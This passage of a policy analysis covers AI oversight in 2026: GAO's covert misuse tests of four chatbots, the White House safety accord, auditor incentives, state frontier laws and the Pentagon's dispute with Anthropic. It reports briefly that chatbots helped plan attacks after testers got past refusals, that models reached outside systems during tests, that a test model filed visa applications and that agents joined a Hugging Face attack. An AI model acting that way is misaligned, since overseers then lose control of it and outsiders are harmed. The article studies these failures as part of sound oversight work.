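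In late November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Before training begins, the company wants to protect its model weights better and improve its alignment standards (requirements for making a model behave as its developer intends). It is moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards.

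Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had caused it. The delay supports the case for version 3.0, since a company evidently can pause without a binding promise. It gives less assurance that Anthropic would pause again. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and their price rose 8% after the announcement, so this pause didn't cost investors anything on the day. A later pause might, and the policy wouldn't require one if a competitor was close behind.

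### The covert tests by Congress's auditor

In spring 2026, GAO tested how well released chatbots resist deliberate misuse, without telling the companies. Policy documents and pauses do not show this. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked GAO to examine malicious uses of AI.

GAO tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026. It worked with experts to develop two scenarios, a bomb intended to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. The testers used paid American accounts and tried to obtain a plan. They then checked the results through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

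All four chatbots produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each named a major city and a specific target, such as a hotel or electrical substation. Two gave an exact date and time, and one suggested a season. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes both plans to attack the power grid as drone attacks, but GAO's results list one with a drone and one with firearms.

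Every chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO got past these obstacles with common techniques. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that one company suspended a tester's account only after the test was over. Two others deleted parts of the conversations, which is of limited use if the user has already copied the text, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were a safety measure or a fault.

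GAO published the report on 18 November. It withheld the prompts, the ways around the safeguards and which chatbot produced each result. This is a reasonable compromise, similar to the one NIST uses for face recognition, but it makes the report less useful to a buyer who wants to know which product is safer.

### What the companies objected to

The companies generally answered that they had improved their products since the spring and would continue to do so. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, as saying it had improved "every layer" of its technology. SpaceXAI also argued that paid accounts in the United States pose less risk than free or foreign ones, which may be true on average but does not prevent a terrorist from buying a subscription.

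Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. It also made the most important criticism of the method, pointing out that GAO had no comparison group using ordinary internet searches and so couldn't measure "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

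This reply fits badly with the summary on the report's web page, where GAO says that the information wasn't new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO may well be right, but it timed only the people with a chatbot. To support the claim, it needed to give the same task to a similar group without one.

OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had written from what the testers had added. MeriTalk reports that the testers did draw on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. This matters because people with GAO's training may get further than a novice would. GAO answered that ChatGPT had still provided information that could be used in an attack.

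OpenAI also reviewed 325 responses from the test and found that three (less than 1%) fell short of its policies. When it repeated the requests with GPT-6 Astra, the newer model refused the three that had led to those responses. This is encouraging, but the company ran the check itself, and repeating old requests is an easy test because a real attacker would try something else after a refusal.

The low percentage is also less reassuring than it looks, because someone planning an attack can ignore 322 harmless answers, and a series of answers that each seem acceptable may add up to a plan. Kevin Walsh, who directed GAO's work, said one company pointed out that most requests led to harmless answers, refusals or safer suggestions. He replied that the testers had still got what they wanted.

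### How much four tests can show

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support a ranking of the four products. GAO tested each chatbot on one scenario, and getting help with a bomb plot may be easier or harder than getting help with an attack on the grid. The tests prove that the safeguards could fail but don't show how often they would, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 2.5%, using the usual 95% confidence interval.

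The plans also contained errors. One proposed an attack on a date when the event wasn't taking place, and others had inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but didn't claim that an attack would have succeeded. It adapted some of its checks for safety and didn't test every instruction.

The companies' main safety policies don't cover ordinary bombs. Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A company could therefore follow its frontier policy and still sell a chatbot that helps plan a car bombing. In their replies, Google and OpenAI relied on other documents, namely Google's rules for users and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A rule won't deter a user who wants to kill people, so prevention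 depends on the safeguards.

OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The same will be true of almost any government test published several months after the testing. GAO finished its report on 16 October and released it a month later, when people were using newer models. To keep up, GAO would have to repeat the tests regularly and publish the results faster.

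GAO has an advantage over the US institute because it answers to Congress, and the White House can't tell it to stop publishing. It also didn't need an agreement with the companies to open an account. But it can't order the companies to change anything, and its report contains no recommendations, since GAO normally directs those at government agencies. Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She has promised an early hearing on AI and wants to look into requiring more rigorous safety tests.

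## The White House accord and auditors hired by the companies

On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before GAO published its chatbot tests, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to check its own safety controls and to have an outsider check them too. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the six (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

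### What the companies signed

Five chief executives signed the accord: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

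The text fits on one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
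- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks whether the company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended".
- The board sets up an independent committee, which oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first commitment applies during training as well as after release. This improves on the companies' own safety policies, which mostly governed release and so did little to prevent the break-ins of summer 2026.

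The third is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor checks whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to review 1% of what its agents do, and it reliably reviews 1%, then it is working as intended. An auditor who thinks it should review everything has no standard in the accord to cite. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor. The companies only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

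The accord doesn't mention discrimination. The word "like" leaves companies free to monitor other harms, but none of them has to ask its auditor whether a model treats men and women equally. The stated aim is to give the public confidence in the technology, but the auditor's reports go to a committee of the board, and nobody is required to publish anything. There is no penalty for a company that ignores its commitments.

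Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable in itself. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories that breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. Regulators or private parties could accuse a company of deceiving its customers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, could act if a listed company misled investors. Courts might also come to treat the four layers as part of the reasonable care they expect of any AI company, including those that didn't sign.

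These possibilities are real, but the accord's vague wording limits them. It is much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust" than to prove that it didn't hire an auditor.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

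An Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force then acted for the first time. Its leaders told AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated", but didn't announce a penalty. At the first official meeting, on 15 October, they adopted a charter and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

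The charter gives the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of regulating too much. It will also consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Michael is building a system for reporting such incidents. The charter describes the AI companies as ultimately responsible for the risks of their models, while the government monitors developments and enforces existing law, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*.

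When Trump announced the task force, the White House had released nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The task force has since acquired some responsibility, as Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross was among the officials behind the halt to the US institute's public reports, so the working group seems unlikely to publish much about how well the companies are doing.

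Another difficulty is that Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which could pursue a signatory for breaking its public promises, and also helps to lead a task force that depends on the signatories' cooperation.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Wiles can extend its mandate or give the work to another body. The president created the task force with a social media post and could dissolve it the same way.

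### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set the first deadlines. CNA, the Singaporean broadcaster, carries the White House's wording:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
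| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting added "heft" to the agreement but still called it nonbinding. The dates help because anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor and, if so, which one.

However, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what the company will count as good enough. The board committees are to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so at their first meetings they will probably have plans to discuss but few audit results.

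A board committee's independence also has limits. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him. A committee there may still ask awkward questions, but it can't easily overrule him.

### What a hired auditor can find

A good auditor can learn a lot if the company cooperates. Suppose a company's monitor has cleared 100,000 agent runs as harmless and the auditor wants to know whether it misses much. The auditor picks just 300 of these runs at random and reads them in full. If 1% of the cleared runs contain serious misbehaviour, the auditor has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them.

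The calculation works only if the auditor draws the sample. If the company selects the 300 runs, it can leave out the worst ones, perhaps without meaning to. If it offers only runs by released models, the sample excludes models still in training, which did much of the damage in summer 2026.

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports serious failures may lose the next contract, and other companies may hear about it. This can bias an audit without any corruption, because auditors make many small judgements, such as whether a flaw is "material" or an explanation is satisfactory. An auditor who wants to keep a client can resolve each doubt in the client's favour.

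On 12 September, before the accord, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can watch problems arise during training, which evaluators who are given a finished model for two weeks cannot do. But embedded evaluators need the company's permission to be there, and the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether.

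METR's investigation at OpenAI is the most encouraging example so far, because it shows that an outsider can publish unfavorable findings about a company whose cooperation it relies on. METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken part. The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and METR drew its own conclusion about the agents' motives.

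METR has some financial independence that an ordinary audit firm lacks. As of 2025, it said that AI companies did not pay it for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still had no legal right to records, so it had to rely on what the companies chose to show it. It also investigated the attack on OpenAI only after the company's controls had failed and the damage was done, whereas the accord's auditors are supposed to find such weaknesses before they cause harm.

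An auditor under the accord that finds a problem can tell the board committee, but it can't stop the training, order a repair or require the company to tell the public. It also has no regulator to report to. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, told the Associated Press that the mission of the government's evaluators is unclear if the largest companies are setting up internal and external evaluations themselves.

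Clayton has pointed to finance as a model because the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop methods of managing risk. In finance, too, companies pay their auditors, but the law requires listed companies to be audited and to publish the auditor's opinion. In 2002, after the auditor Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron, Congress set up a board to inspect auditors. The accord uses auditors but has no similar body to inspect them.

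### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides direct evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. Polluting factories there had to have regular environmental audits by private firms, which the factories hired. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator at 473 plants and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

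They assigned plants to two groups at random. The plants in the comparison group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made several changes:

- The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor got a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

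Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report wrongly that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms can't fully explain the improvement.

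The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs. Better audits changed the plants' behaviour even though the legal limits stayed the same.

The lesson about incentives should apply to AI companies, whose auditors have the same reason to please a client. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, how they were paid and how their work was checked, none of which the accord changes. But because the experiment made all three changes together, its results don't show how much changing the payment alone would achieve.

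Three other differences make the result harder to apply to AI companies. First, an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and check the reading against the limit. No equivalent number shows whether an AI company's controls work, though a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Second, Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant that broke the limit, which gave the plants a reason to care about an honest reading. Third, there were enough pollution auditors to assign them at random. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some may have already worked for several of the six companies.

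An AI version of the reform would still be feasible. The companies could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign evaluators from an approved list and rotate them every year or two. With only six companies, this wouldn't take much administration. The companies could no longer veto an evaluator who had recently worked for a rival, so the rules would need waiting periods to address their worries about trade secrets.

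### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried something closer to the accord. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme of principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. Members had to commit to the programme, but the association didn't expel or publicly punish those that fell short, and in the early years it didn't require outside audits.

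King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members became cleaner, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous they were, with the amount expected from a facility of its size and industry.

Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others in their industries to begin with. After it began, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox thought some had joined to benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work, which is easy when no members are expelled.

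The study was observational, and its statistical adjustments may not have removed every difference between companies that joined and those that didn't. Responsible Care might also have pushed non-members to improve, which would make the programme look less effective in the comparison. The accord's external auditors and small number of signatories give it an advantage over the early programme. A chemical company that cheated could hide among many others, but journalists will notice if one of six AI companies has no auditor in January.

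But King and Lenox could do the study only because federal law had required plants to report their toxic emissions since the late 1980s, and the government published the figures. No comparable public record exists for dangerous behaviour by AI models, so researchers may have no way to find out whether the six signatories improve faster than Microsoft or Amazon over the next ten years.

### State laws on frontier developers

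Several states have written parts of the accord into law. Their laws cover catastrophic harm rather than discrimination, and differ on whether an outsider must check the developer.

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

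The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computer systems without injuring anyone may therefore not qualify.

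New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It also requires a published framework, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be a permanent regulator for frontier developers, which California's law does not create. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

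Illinois requires safety audits under Senate Bill 315. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out the state for adding these audits to the transparency plans and incident reports that other states require. Under a law like this, a developer can dismiss a particular auditor but can't go without an audit. This removes the easiest way to escape a bad report, but it matters less if the developer can then hire a more lenient auditor.

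California has begun to deal with that problem. In autumn 2026 the state enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring report. Two California bills pursued the idea in different ways:

- Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 draft, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about their conduct. This resembles a professional register.
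- Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

A register helps the public identify auditors with a record of misconduct, but it doesn't change who pays them. Certification gives developers a reason to volunteer for an examination, but it could also protect a company that found an undemanding certifier, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely. New York City's hiring law shows the risk of weak supervision, since the city missed most of the potential violations that the state comptroller later found at companies with published audits.

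Congress could soon add a federal duty, since the FRONTIER Act includes independent third-party evaluation.

### The case for voluntary rules

At the signing ceremony, Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

One advantage of self-regulation is speed. Six companies can agree on a page of text in an afternoon and revise it when models change, whereas Colorado needed two years to pass, postpone and replace its law. But the accord has not been especially fast so far. The companies have had three months just to hire an auditor, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 exactly one year before the White House ceremony. A legislature can also keep its rules current by writing the duty into law and leaving the technical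 standards to a body that can update them.

Letting the companies write these standards together also creates legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and Crowell & Moring warns that regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. A statute could avoid much of this risk by having a public body write the standards.

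The companies also know more about their models than any official does. This is a good reason to involve them in writing the rules, but not to let them judge their own compliance. They also lack some of the relevant knowledge. In June 2026, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the federal government has access to classified intelligence and expertise in weapons that no private company can replicate. It also called for democratic processes to settle the main choices about AI safety. OpenAI had thus made the case for going further than the accord three months before signing it.

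The third reason is competition with China. If compliance takes engineers away from research or delays a release, Chinese developers may catch up. A badly written law could do this. But the accord's signatories promised to carry out the four layers "regardless of whether this is required", so a law with the same content would add little work for companies that meant to keep their promise. It would also make companies liable for failing to carry out the layers, and it would cover Microsoft and Amazon. Chinese developers also face compulsory assessments, and in spring 2026 the US institute estimated that the best Chinese model was still about eight months behind the American frontier.

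## When the government is the customer: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the "unbiased AI" rules

Four days before Dario Amodei signed the White House accord, a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could treat his company, Anthropic, as a risk to national security. The dispute began when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop safeguards from its terms of use. The government has also used its purchasing power to demand that the AI models it buys be free of political bias.

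### The two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

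Both exclusions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see what officials asked Claude Gov, the version for national security users, so it might never have found out if an official had ignored the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company three days to accept.

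Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since a model can hardly be both too dangerous for the military to buy and so important that the military must be able to commandeer it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

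### The penalties

The government then took three steps within a week:

- On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and some others got six months to phase it out.
- About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence.
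- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

Congress passed one of these laws in 2010 because it feared that enemies could attack military computer systems through the companies that supply them. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim, because Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and argued instead that the company might hide a flaw in a future version.

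No evaluation had found such a flaw. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and the government's records contain no explanation of why those tests wouldn't be enough. Any developer could hide something in a model well enough for a test to miss it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

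The government also didn't behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, although in June the government restricted Mythos and Fable through export controls.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The San Francisco case went to Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case. She suspended the penalties in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful.

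Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. But she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

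On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

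Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training and updates. The court also pointed to government requests that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Lin describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

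Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better, because a restriction that a company writes into its contract and defends in public isn't hidden sabotage. The majority's reasoning could also apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests, which all the leading American developers do.

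Together, the rulings leave Anthropic's customers in different positions:

| Customer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | May exclude Claude from its systems |
| Defence contractors | May not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but may use it elsewhere |
| Other federal agencies | May use Claude |

Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic has meanwhile been looking for customers elsewhere in the government, and by 1 December it was offering its cybersecurity model Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

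On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the split between the two courts may also encourage the judges to grant the request.

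### Who decides how the military uses a model

The Pentagon bases its argument on democracy. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws that limit the military, and courts enforce them. Amodei is unelected, so if he can forbid a use that Congress allows, he has a say in national defence that voters didn't give him and can't take away. Another company might use the same power for worse reasons, for instance to stop the army from helping a country whose government the company dislikes.

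The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic's limits would be impractical during operations. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to return a call. The Pentagon also can't easily plan an operation around several models if each has different restrictions.

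Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. But he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about its product. It knew from training and testing Claude how the model fails, and it didn't think Claude could reliably run lethal weapons without human control. In refusing to supply Claude for this use, even if it was legal, Anthropic wasn't telling the Pentagon what to do with its weapons. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

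On surveillance, Anthropic argued that "lawful" is a weak standard because the law didn't anticipate AI. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records of where people went, what they bought and whom they wrote to. When only human analysts could read the records, combining them took so much work that most people kept their privacy. An AI model could combine them into a profile of every person in a city without any change in the law.

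The two sides' arguments conflict less than their language suggests. The Pentagon has a good reason not to buy a model whose restrictions it can't accept, and perhaps to keep that model out of its contractors' military work. But its argument doesn't justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for payroll. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer pointed out that the Pentagon could stop buying new versions if it didn't trust its own tests, Courthouse News reports.

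Anthropic's argument also has a limit. Knowing how its model fails gives a developer good grounds for refusing a use that the model can't handle, but no special authority on how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Congress should decide that, but until it does, Anthropic can reasonably decline to take part.

The designation may also affect safeguards at other companies. In October, 17 former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties told the appeals court that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

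### What other developers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

In July, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts rule out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, this list is longer than Anthropic's.

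It is unclear why the Pentagon would punish Anthropic for two restrictions and accept three from OpenAI. OpenAI's restrictions may be weaker in practice. A clause that bans surveillance only where the law already forbids it would be compatible with "all lawful uses" and would not limit the Pentagon any further. Lin concluded that the restrictions mattered less than Anthropic's public criticism. Both explanations may be partly true.

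These contractual safeguards can also change easily. Anthropic privately negotiated away most of its restrictions on military use, and Hegseth issued a memo changing what the Pentagon would accept. Neither had to hold a hearing or ask for public comment. If Amodei had given in on 27 February, the contract would have lost its ban on mass surveillance, and the Americans it protected would have had no say. OpenAI could revise its principles just as easily. It supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, and laws would be harder for either side to change.

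### The order on "woke AI"

For civilian agencies, the government's main demand concerns what a model says. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to federal purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
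- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The complaint is fair, because someone who asks for a picture of a historical Viking should get an accurate one.

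"Bias" here means a political slant in a model's answers, not worse results for some groups. A model can have either problem without the other. For example, a chatbot that summarises applications for a benefits office might discuss abortion and gun control evenhandedly but still write less favourable summaries for applicants with foreign names. The contract would require political balance, but the White House's general rules on agencies' use of AI, memorandum M-25-21, no longer separately require a comparison between groups.

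The neutrality principle depends partly on intent, since it forbids developers from deliberately building in a slant. But a model, like hiring software, may pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it.

### How an agency is supposed to check

The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and new contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier violated the principles and failed to correct the problem, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the model.

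Agencies check compliance mainly through documents from the supplier. At a minimum, an agency should get the rules on acceptable use, a description of the model, instructions for users and a way for users to report bad answers. It can also ask how the supplier trained the model, what standing instructions the model receives and how the model performed on bias tests. The order tells the budget office to avoid demands for sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

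This is a light burden, and a supplier can comply partly by being open about its choices. But the guidance sets no common test or pass mark, so two agencies could read the same documents and disagree about whether a model is neutral. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems.

A common way to test for political slant is to give a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a higher minimum wage, and compare the answers. Anthropic did this with 1,350 pairs in November 2025. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. But Anthropic chose the requests, and the main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an agency would want someone else to repeat the test.

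Even an independent tester would face several problems:

- Answers depend on the wording. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models gave different answers to a political questionnaire when they could reply freely instead of having to choose an option.
- Small differences may be chance. If a model treats the conservative request worse in 12 of 200 pairs and the liberal one worse in 8, a gap at least that large would arise about half the time in a model with no slant.
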